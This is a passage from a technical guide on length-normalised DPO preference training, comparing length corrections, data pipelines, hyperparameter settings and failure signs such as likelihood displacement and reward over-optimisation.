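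The same experiments help to explain SimPO's target margin. Adding a constant margin to DPO steadily reduced performance, with or without length normalisation. Meng and colleagues similarly found that it made no real difference on Mistral Base and lowered performance from 26.8% to 23.0% on Mistral Instruct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SimPO's margin substitutes for a reference model. This matches the per-pair margin in the earlier rearrangement of the normalised loss. RainbowPO combines the SFT model, as a reference, with a constant margin.

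### Other corrections for length

R-DPO puts a price on length. Park and colleagues subtract α|y| from the reward in the KL-penalised objective, where α is the price of each token. The optimal policy becomes:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus β log Z(x), plus α|y|. The Z(x) terms cancel within a pair as they do in plain DPO, which leaves:

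margin of R-DPO = margin of plain DPO + α × (|chosen| − |rejected|)

With α at 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 300 tokens longer starts with a margin of +3 and an error term of 0.05. If the rejected response is 300 tokens longer, the margin starts at −3 and the error term is 0.95. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen.

The sign of the length term is easy to get wrong. *RainbowPO* writes the length-regularised reward as the log-ratio minus α|y|. Subtracting α|y| is correct for a reward that the policy maximises, but it must be added to the implicit reward inside the loss. Subtracting it there would make training push hardest on pairs whose chosen response is longer.

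Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) propose length-desensitised DPO (LD-DPO) in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. LD-DPO counts every token fully up to the length of the shorter response, and gives each token beyond that point a weight α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, LD-DPO is plain DPO, and at α = 0 it ignores the extra tokens in the longer response.

The method is stronger than the paper's theoretical argument for it. That argument relies on the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability, which is larger for the less probable response, usually the longer one. But training changes the model's parameters, and a given change in a response's log-probability changes its probability in proportion to that probability. The two effects cancel, leaving the gradient derived earlier, in which long responses dominate only because they contain more tokens.

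SamPO (Lu et al., 2024) randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as there are in the shorter one. On average, the margin in the loss is then the difference between the two responses' average log-ratios, multiplied by β and by the shorter length. SamPO is therefore close to normalised DPO with a β that grows with the length of the shorter response, plus random variation from the sampling.

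The following table applies these corrections to the earlier pair, in which the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of +3, and the rejected response has 400 tokens and a log-ratio of +4. The rejected response's log-ratio is assumed to be spread evenly over its tokens.

| Loss | Correction | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | none | −0.10 |
| Normalised DPO, β = 5 | divide each log-ratio by the response's length | +0.10 |
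| R-DPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | add α times the difference in length | −3.10 |
| LD-DPO, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 | give half weight to tokens beyond the shorter length | +0.05 |
| SamPO, β = 0.1 | sample 100 tokens from the longer response | +0.20 on average |

Unlike the other corrections, R-DPO penalises length itself. It keeps pushing the policy towards the short chosen response until the log-ratios outweigh the 300-token difference. The other corrections reduce the effect of length on the margin, and they already rank this pair correctly.

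Liu and colleagues compared all of these methods except normalised DPO on the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The table shows their AlpacaEval 2 results averaged over the six models.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 19.7% | 285 |
| Plain DPO | 21.8% | 337 |
| SimPO | 21.7% | 316 |
| R-DPO | 22.5% | 278 |
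| SamPO | 23.0% | 316 |
| LD-DPO | 25.4% | 270 |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate on all six models. But the researchers tried ten values of α for it, from 0.1 to 1.0, and used fixed settings for the other methods, including β = 0.1 for plain DPO. LD-DPO with α = 1 is plain DPO, so the best of the ten values will almost never score below it. The comparison therefore probably overstates LD-DPO's advantage.

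In the search, the best α, which controls how much the extra tokens in a longer response count, was 0.3 for Llama 2 Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 Instruct. Lowering it to zero made results worse. The end of a long response evidently contains some information about its quality, so a loss that removes all influence of length can discard part of what the judges were rewarding.

These rankings depend heavily on tuning, as SimPO's results show. SimPO beat plain DPO by 4.4 points on Llama 3 Instruct in Meng and colleagues' original paper, but lost by 1.1 points in Liu's experiments. Meng and colleagues tuned every method, while Liu's team used one SimPO setting throughout and trained on the original UltraFeedback responses. Better labels also narrow the gap in raw win rate. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama 3 Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model, SimPO and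 plain DPO both scored 47.5%. SimPO was ahead only after the length correction, by 53.7% to 48.2%, because its responses were shorter.

A model can also score well on chat but get worse at other tasks. That SimPO model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 78.5% before preference training to 57.4% after it. Halving the learning rate kept accuracy at 77.0% but reduced the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 44.6%. Google's Gemma 2 did not show this trade-off. SimPO raised its win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, and its mathematics score stayed about the same. Plain DPO raised the same model's win rate to 67.8%, also without loss of mathematical ability.

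### What speaks for each choice

The most useful check before choosing a loss is to compare the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen responses are clearly longer and the extra length does not reflect better content, normalised DPO is a good first choice. It keeps the reference model and adds no new setting. In the largest search, it matched plain DPO's quality with shorter responses.

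If the lengths are balanced, plain DPO is at least as good a starting point. Both clear failures of normalisation occurred on such data. Plain DPO also suits tasks where detail is valuable, or where one wrong token decides the label, as in the mathematics pairs mentioned earlier. Its main risk is verbosity, so response length needs monitoring from the first few hundred steps.

R-DPO is the most direct option for a developer who wants to control length, because α sets an explicit penalty per token. In Park's experiments, a low β with a length penalty produced responses as short as those from plain DPO at β = 0.5, and win rates were up to 20% higher. But the penalty applies to useful tokens as well as padding, and a suitable α depends on how long responses need to be.

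LD-DPO is worth trying when long responses contain both substance and padding, provided there is time to tune α. The evidence for it comes mainly from one set of experiments with uneven tuning. SamPO has no α to tune, but its average gain over plain DPO in those experiments was only 1.2 points.

SimPO has the strongest chat results when well tuned, and it needs no reference model. In Meng and colleagues' tests, dropping the reference model reduced training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. However, SimPO has two settings to tune, and nothing in its loss keeps the model close to the starting model. This makes it a riskier choice when the model has abilities that the preference data do not cover.

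A fair comparison of plain and normalised DPO needs the same number of runs for each, the same choice of epochs, and β values matched using the average response length. Win rates with and without a length correction, along with results on a test with checkable answers, can then show whether shorter responses have lost padding or content.

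## Preparing the data and running the training

Length-normalised DPO starts from an SFT model, which serves as both the initial policy and the reference model. The developer gathers prompts, samples several responses to each, has a judge rate them and turns the ratings into preference pairs. The training program then computes the reference model's log-probability for every response, updates the policy and saves checkpoints for comparison. Tülu 3 is a good example because its developers released the data, code and settings along with the models.

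### From prompts to preference pairs

Lambert and colleagues took many of their prompts from Tülu 3's SFT data. Others came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 22 and sampled a response from each. For some prompts, one response came from Tülu 3's own SFT model. Researchers call such responses on-policy, and responses from other models off-policy.

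GPT-4o then rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and the program drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. If four responses average 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2 points. Always rejecting the worst response would give the widest gap, but the training data would include fewer close comparisons.

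| Source of the pairs | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, one response from the SFT model | 19,444 | 19,444 |
| SFT prompts, responses from other models | 96,911 | 96,911 |
| Instructions with added constraints | 65,530 | 65,530 |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | 10,792 |
| WildChat prompts already used in SFT | 17,207 | 17,207 |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | – | 82,783 |
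| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | 41,635 |
| Synthetic prompts with constraints | 19,890 | – |
| Total | 271,409 | 334,302 |

The synthetic prompts with constraints did not need ratings. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one of its constraints, and a response to the relaxed version became the rejected response to the original. For example, if the original asks for a poem without capital letters, a response to a version without that rule will probably contain them. The two responses therefore differ in the skill the pair is meant to teach.

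The data also must not contain the test questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later family of open models, describes a filter based on the Tülu 3 procedure. The filter removes a training example if it contains at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test question from the evaluation sets.

### What the data experiments found

When Lambert and colleagues varied parts of this pipeline, scores rose with the number of unique prompts, but extra pairs for the same prompts did not help. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, enough for six pairs, so they could expand 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts. The average score barely changed, and results on reading comprehension, school mathematics and chat fell slightly. They conclude that collecting new prompts is more useful than forming more pairs from old ones.

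Prompts not used in the SFT stage did slightly better than prompts reused from it in a comparison of 100,000 of each. But for the 8B model, reused WildChat prompts worked better alone than combined with unused ones, so the final 8B mix leaves out the 82,783 unused WildChat prompts.

Including the SFT model's own responses improved the average score compared with using only data generated by other models. This fits the coverage argument, since the loss then acts on responses the policy is likely to generate.

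The choice of judge had little effect. On 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. For comparison, changing only the random seed during SFT moved the 8B model's average by 0.3 points and the 70B model's by 2.6. Using an open judge therefore seems to reduce quality only slightly, and the exact ranking of judges is uncertain.

Lambert and colleagues made synthetic preference sets for instruction-following, mathematics and code, but only the instruction-following set improved the skill it targeted. Their final data mix still beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model. They suggest that the larger model gained more because many of UltraFeedback's responses come from models weaker than the 70B model.

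Liquid AI relied more heavily on the model's own responses for LFM2. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report*, the company started with about a million conversations and sampled five responses to each from the SFT model. A jury of language models scored these and the responses already in the data. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, with ties going to the model's own responses. For instruction-following data, a larger model also revised the chosen responses. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering.

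### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000. They tested a way to avoid ratings by taking every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller model of the same family.

The Tülu 3 8B SFT model was trained on preference pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected responses from the weaker Qwen 2.5 1.5B. This raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 preference data. The trained model also scored well above Qwen 2.5 3B, which averaged 57.5.

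The delta learning hypothesis explains this by proposing that the policy learns from the difference, or delta, between the two responses, and can do so even if neither is better than what it already writes. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, while DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1. The policy learned to add headings but not when to stop, so training on a simple difference can also push it far beyond the examples in the data.

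Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Here a model is a list of weights that defines a direction, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one. Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.8 and two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating either teacher would make the student worse. But preference training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, which has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along the correct direction.

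The teachers' errors are also part of the difference, and they do harm if they align with the student's errors. The student improves if:

(0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.8²) − 0.8 × overlap of errors > 0

The overlap must therefore be below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and their overlap is close to zero. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, so they are less certain to meet this condition.

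Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap widened, until the difference in average rating reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse than it was before training. Labels based on model size agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 80.5% of the time, and relabelling the best dataset with GPT-4o gave a similar average score of 62.9.

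Olmo 3's developers used this approach for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Further SFT on reasoning from Qwen3 32B had made their model worse, so they instead used Qwen3 32B's responses as the chosen ones and Qwen3 0.6B's as the rejected ones, across 200,000 prompts. They filtered only the chosen responses, because an error in a rejected response may make the contrast more useful.

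After DPO, the 32B model's score rose from 66.2% to 70.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 75.8% to 81.9% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. However, its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, fell from 83.9% to 80.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0%.

### When a single pair of models falls short

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results with length-normalised DPO in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They used single pairs of models to regenerate the responses in OLMo 2 1B's preference dataset, which uses many models and a judge. Training on the original data raised the model's average score over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs.

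They attribute this to habits that distinguish the two generating models but have nothing to do with quality. If a share p of the stronger model's responses has some feature, and a share q of the weaker model's does, the best guess from that feature alone identifies the chosen response with probability:

1/2 + |p − q| / 2

For example, if the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, the policy can order 75% of pairs correctly from bullet points alone. More data from the same two models does not weaken this shortcut. In a dataset from many models, the same model can write the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another, so such habits partly cancel out.

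Length is the most obvious shortcut. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs in the original dataset. Dividing by length removes the direct advantage of extra tokens, but other differences between the responses remain. Pairs from two sizes of OLMo 2 gave poor results even though their lengths were balanced. On school mathematics, a classifier that used only formatting ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models, and every time for another.

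Curci and colleagues also drew the responses from nine models, still without a judge. This improved average results for three of the four trained models, but the results remained well below those from judged data.

The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Geng and colleagues tried three pairs of models. The best pair led to a score of 63.4, which matched Tülu 3, and the others led to 61.1 and 59.3. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure. Preference data from two sizes of ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to use search, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark.

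It is also unclear what the policy learns from such pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8B model on pairs of mathematics responses from a single model, using every combination of right and wrong answers as the preferred and rejected responses. All four combinations raised its accuracy, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Accuracy rose even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right, so correct answers cannot explain the whole gain.

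A developer with access to several models and a judge has good reason to use them, and can supplement the resulting data with strong-and-weak pairs. Olmo 3's developers combined both kinds of data for its chat model, which answers without long reasoning, and found that the benefits were complementary.

### Two ways to save memory

The reference model stays frozen, so the program can compute its log-probability for each response once and reuse the result. Lambert and colleagues did this for the whole dataset before training, then removed the reference model from memory. The 8B mix needs two stored numbers per pair, about 543,000 in total, which take up roughly 2 megabytes. A 70B reference model would take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

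The stored reference log-probabilities are valid only if training uses exactly the same tokens. A developer who changes the chat template, the length limit or the response mask has to compute them again. As a check, the first training loss should be 0.69. The stored values cover only responses in the dataset, so measuring KL divergence on new responses requires loading the reference model again.

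The second saving comes from running the chosen and rejected responses through the policy separately. Standard DPO code joins them into one batch, which doubles the number of sequences the model processes at once. When Lambert and colleagues separated them, peak memory fell and the training loss stayed almost unchanged. Memory use does not halve, because the program still has to keep some results from both passes until it computes the gradient.

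### Settings and the number of updates

The Tülu 3 models trained for one epoch with β = 5 and 128 pairs per update. The 8B run used 271,409 pairs, so it had about 2,120 updates. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of the run and then fell linearly. Training took 10 hours on 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs for the 8B model and 19 hours on 64 H100s for the 70B model.

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter mathematics model that learned from a larger model's solutions, then went through a short DPO stage with the same loss. Its preference pairs are the mathematics part of Olmo 3's reasoning data. The finished model scores 94% on AIME 2026, but three reinforcement-learning runs came after DPO, so the score does not show how much DPO contributed.

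| Model | β | Peak learning rate | Pairs per update | Updates | Peak rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 2,120 | 0.0011 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 2,610 | 0.0005 |
| LFM2 | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,048 | 680 | 0.0005 |
| Limite 1B | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 140 | 0.0004 |

The last column is a rough upper limit on how far the optimiser can move each parameter. The true limit is about half as large, because the learning rate falls during training. The recipes differ by a factor of 15 in learning rate and almost 19 in the number of updates, but the product of the two differs by a factor of less than three. A developer who trains on much more data should therefore consider a lower learning rate.

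The best learning rate also depends on the data. With an earlier preference mix, the Tülu 3 70B model scored 72.7 at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 71.2 at 2 × 10⁻⁷. With the final mix, it scored 71.1 at the higher rate and 74.4 at the lower one. It therefore makes sense to settle the data before tuning the learning rate.

β = 5 suits responses of a few hundred tokens, but its effect changes with length. For a 10,000-token reasoning trace, it acts like a plain β of 0.0005. For very short responses, it may be too strict. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses a normalised β of 0.5, together with an SFT term, to train Qwen3.5-4B on data that include tool calls of about 7.5 words. At ten tokens, 0.5 acts like a plain β of 0.05, whereas 5 would act like 0.5.

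Tülu 3's limit of 2,048 tokens covers the prompt and response together. If the program cuts off a longer response, the loss no longer includes the end token, and the label refers to text the policy never sees. Dropping such pairs is safer. The OLMo 2 7B experiment in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which also uses β = 5, keeps only pairs in which both sequences are shorter than 2,048 tokens. LFM2's developers likewise removed samples longer than their limit of 1,024 tokens. Limite's reasoning traces needed a limit of 65,536 tokens, and every pair fitted within it.

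### LFM2's family of losses

LFM2's developers treated normalised DPO as one member of a broader family. For one pair, the general loss is:

−[ω × f(Δ − m) + λ × g(δ)]

Δ is the margin of normalised DPO, and m is a constant target margin like the one in SimPO. δ = σ(r_c) − σ(r_r), where r_c and r_r are the length-normalised implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The weights ω and λ set the strength of the two terms, and the developer chooses the functions f and g. Normalised DPO has ω = 1, f = log σ, m = 0 and λ = 0. Setting ω = 0, λ = 1 and g(δ) = δ gives a normalised version of APO-zero, a loss designed to raise the chosen response's reward and lower the rejected one's.

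The combined loss uses f = log σ, g(δ) = δ, ω = 1, m = 0.1 and λ = 0.2. For the earlier example pair, the normalised rewards are 0.15 and 0.05, so Δ is 0.10 and δ is about 0.025. The combined loss is 0.693 − 0.005 = 0.688.

The second term matters more if both rewards drift. If they fall to −3.0 and −3.1, Δ is still 0.10, but δ shrinks to about 0.004 and the loss rises slightly. A given margin therefore produces a lower loss near the reference model than far below it. At λ = 0.2 this effect is weak, because the second term can never change the loss by more than 0.2.

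### Setting the loss in a library

The Allen Institute for AI's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* guide covers open-instruct, the code behind Tülu 3. Its DPO script uses the length-normalised loss, `dpo_norm`, by default and automatically caches the reference log-probabilities. No training loss appears until caching finishes, so a long wait at the start is normal.

Hugging Face's TRL library uses plain DPO by default, and several of its other defaults also differ from the Tülu 3 recipe. The following configuration reproduces the 8B settings on eight GPUs:

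```python
from trl import DPOConfig

args = DPOConfig(
    loss_type=["sigmoid_norm"],      # default: plain DPO
    beta=5.0,                        # default: 0.1
    learning_rate=5e-7,              # default: 1e-6
    lr_scheduler_type="linear",
    warmup_steps=212,                # a tenth of the run
    num_train_epochs=1,              # default: 3
    max_length=2048,                 # default: 1024
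    per_device_train_batch_size=4,   # 4 pairs x 4 steps x 8 GPUs = 128
    gradient_accumulation_steps=4,
    precompute_ref_log_probs=True,   # default: False
)
```

TRL cannot precompute reference log-probabilities if the run streams its dataset, uses the memory-saving Liger kernel, or updates the reference model during training.

β is the most important setting to check. A plain-DPO value such as 0.1 is far too small for the normalised loss, and it is especially easy to carry over in open-instruct, where the normalised loss is the default. Leaving β = 5 in place after switching to plain DPO almost stops training, because a gap of only 0.4 nats between two whole-response log-ratios gives a margin of 2, which already reduces the error term to 0.12.

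Published values of β can mislead in the same way. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, gives β = 0.5, the same as the Qwen3.5-4B experiment. But LLM-jp-4's loss sums the log-probabilities without dividing by length, so for a 1,000-token response its β is equivalent to a normalised value of 500.

### Selecting a checkpoint

Olmo 3's developers trained candidate models for one epoch with different learning rates and dataset sizes. They compared the candidates on a suite of benchmarks and then read their responses to a set of test questions. They tuned dataset size because they had found that stopping early was important for good results.

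Small differences between checkpoints can be noise. *Olmo 3* gives standard deviations for repeated evaluations of the same model, which average 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.25 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The difference between two single AlpacaEval runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.75 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one checkpoint is better. Averaging repeated evaluations reduces this noise but takes a lot of compute. Evaluation used 10% to 20% of the compute budget while the Olmo 3 team developed its 7B recipe.

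Lambert and colleagues used one group of benchmarks to guide development and kept another for the final evaluation, to avoid overrating whichever of many candidates had been luckiest. Curci and colleagues chose β and the learning rate using questions that were not in their final tests, such as the training set of a school mathematics benchmark.

LFM2's developers combined the weights of candidate models from several training runs, using different methods, and kept the combinations that scored best. Merging requires no further training, so trying a new combination takes little more compute than evaluating it.

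## Signs of failure during training and what to do about them

A DPO run can make a model worse while its loss falls smoothly. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination beat the SFT model in an estimated 73% of comparisons, and the worst combinations lost to it. These experiments, like most of those below, used plain DPO, but the normalised loss can fail in the same ways because it also learns from the difference between two rewards on a limited set of labelled pairs.

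### The chosen response becomes less probable

The loss can fall even when both responses lose probability. The table shows two policies trained at β = 5 on a pair of 100-token responses.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the chosen response | +10 | −10 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected response | −30 | −50 |
| Margin | +2 | +2 |
| Loss | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probability of the chosen response | 22,000 times higher | 22,000 times lower |

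*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the second outcome likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. This is harmless if those responses are paraphrases of the chosen one, but they can also be much worse.

The simplest experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. With "No" as the chosen token and "Never" as the rejected one, OLMo-1B's probability for "No" fell from an average of 0.85 to a low of 0.01. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

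A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying an internal vector for the text so far with a vector for the token. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each vector is a single number, and the token values are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" (the chosen token) and −1.5 for the more emphatic "Never" (the rejected token). The direction is then −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, towards "Yes". A step of that size changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +0.5, −0.5 and −0.75. The score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the odds of "Yes" against "No" have grown by a factor of 2.7. Training also changes the token vectors, which this example leaves out.

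For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the internal vectors at each token position:

score = (sum of chosen vectors) · (sum of rejected vectors) − ‖sum of chosen vectors‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Among models trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, those trained on higher-scoring sets always showed larger falls. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the size of the fall.

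High-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response, which contributes more vectors to the sum. For the normalised loss, the same calculation uses averages instead of sums. Suppose the average chosen vector has a squared length of 1, and its dot product with the average rejected vector is 0.5. For a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 400, the original score is 100 × 400 × 0.5 − 100² = +10,000, which predicts a fall. The score with averages is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which predicts a rise. Normalisation should therefore help when the rejected response is much longer. It helps less when the two responses have nearly the same content, because the score is then close to zero and effects like the one in the "Yes" and "No" example can decide the outcome.

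Such near-duplicates are common in safety data. To teach models to refuse unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on this data instead lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

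Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, but raised the rates less. A simpler filter drops safety pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply. These pairs tended to have the highest scores, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates.

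A developer can detect displacement by logging the chosen responses' average log-ratio per token on a few hundred held-out pairs. The function below also returns the lowest log-ratio of any single token in a typical response.

```python
import torch

@torch.no_grad()
def displacement(policy_logps, ref_logps, mask):
    # log-probability of each token in the chosen responses, under
    # the policy and the reference model; mask is 1 on response tokens
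    ratio = policy_logps - ref_logps
    average = (ratio * mask).sum(-1) / mask.sum(-1)
    lowest = ratio.masked_fill(mask == 0, float("inf")).min(-1).values
    return average.mean(), lowest.median()
```

A moderate fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses is normal, especially if the reference model was trained on those responses during SFT. In the summarisation runs of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the win rate rose at first as the chosen responses became less probable, and dropped only after their probability had fallen further. A falling average therefore doesn't justify stopping training, but it is a reason to sample new responses and check them.

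### Apple's regulariser and the outlier tokens

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, a paper from Apple, add a penalty to the normalised loss that discourages both responses from losing probability together. If p(y) is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, the penalty is:

λ × (log[(p(chosen) + p(rejected)) / (p_ref(chosen) + p_ref(rejected))])²

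Suppose the reference model gives the two responses in the table above average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.0, so the reference sum is 0.449 + 0.368 = 0.817. Policy 1 changes the sum to 0.769 and policy 2 changes it to 0.630. At λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.0004 and 0.0068, both small next to the loss of 0.13. But the DPO loss does not depend on the common level of the two log-ratios, so even a weak penalty can influence that level.

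Im and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that DPO ignores the partition function, which should stay at 1. This is unconvincing because a language model's probabilities sum to 1 with or without the penalty, and the sum of two geometric means is not the probability of the pair. The penalty works more like the absolute term in LFM2's loss, which also anchors the level of the two rewards.

The paper tests the penalty on length-normalised DPO with three models trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

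| | Length-controlled, no penalty | Length-controlled, with penalty | Raw, no penalty | Raw, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.2% | 22.1% | 16.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28.5% | 29.4% | 30.6% | 31.8% |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 7.3% | 8.0% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The penalty slightly improved all six results. In the paper's main comparison, the penalised method has different length-controlled scores (25.5%, 25.0% and 9.9%). For every model, the gap between the method's two scores is larger than the gain from the penalty.

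The paper's larger improvements are over plain DPO, so they combine the effects of the penalty and normalisation. On Llama, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.7% to 25.0%, a relative gain of 15%, although the paper reports more than 20%. The combined method raised the starting model's average accuracy on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.0 points, whereas plain DPO lowered it by 3.2 points.

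In the same comparison, training Llama with plain DPO plus an SFT term lowered its length-controlled win rate from 18.8% to 4.1%. The SFT term had preserved refusals in Razin's experiment, but it is suitable only when the chosen responses are good enough to imitate, and it is doubtful that UltraFeedback's are.

Im and colleagues also examined which tokens lose probability. After plain DPO on Llama, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. A single token like this could account for policy 2's entire log-ratio on the chosen response. Their figures for Mistral and OLMo imply that fewer than 5% of tokens caused about two thirds of the net fall. On Mistral, more than half of these outliers were word fragments, and many of the rest were function words or punctuation. This helps to explain how a model can write better responses while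 the chosen ones become less probable, because the policy may make only a few of their tokens much less likely.

The penalty made the outliers milder on Llama. On OLMo, the lowest log-ratio of any token rose from −57 to −28, but on Mistral it fell from −23 to −40. The average over all tokens also fell further on both OLMo and Mistral. This may be because the penalised runs used learning rates about three times as high as those in the plain DPO runs. The penalty is worth trying if displacement accompanies a loss of quality, but the evidence does not justify using it by default.

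### Implicit reward accuracy rises while quality falls

Training programs usually log implicit reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. This measures how the policy ranks existing responses, not the quality of the responses it writes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared runs with DPO, IPO and a third loss, and found no clear relation between accuracy and win rate within any one model size. Training loss did not predict win rate any better.

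The paper's main experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They ran each loss with seven values of β to cover a range of KL budgets, or distances from the reference model. All three losses showed the familiar rise and fall in win rate as the KL divergence grew, and runs with large budgets often peaked after only a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, and the largest was the most resistant.

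Gao's formula for reward-model over-optimisation fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the data show that win rates rise and then fall but don't determine the exact curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) infers from the early onset of over-optimisation that it is intrinsic to preference-based training. That inference goes further than the evidence, because the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO.

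The loss on held-out pairs can also be misleading, because it can rise while accuracy improves. For example, a policy might order 65 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of +1 on those and −1 on the rest, for an average loss of 0.66. If it later orders 70 correctly, with a margin of +4 on those and −4 on the rest, the average loss rises to 1.22. You can't tell from either change whether the policy's own responses have improved.

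Mahadik and colleagues measured how well validation loss works for choosing settings. On a scale where 0 is the best setting tested and 1 the worst, the setting with the lowest loss scored 0.62 on chat benchmarks, averaged over the five model sizes. For the smallest model, it was the worst setting tested. This is partly because β changes the scale of the loss, but even among runs with the same β, the correlation between low loss and good results ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

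Their experiments also suggest a way to choose settings with less compute. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings by benchmark results already resembled the final ranking, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90. A developer can therefore start several runs, evaluate their responses after a third of the steps, and continue only the most promising. For the 4B model, this method would have found the best setting, whereas reusing the 1.7B model's best setting would have given the worst result of the nine settings tested on both models.

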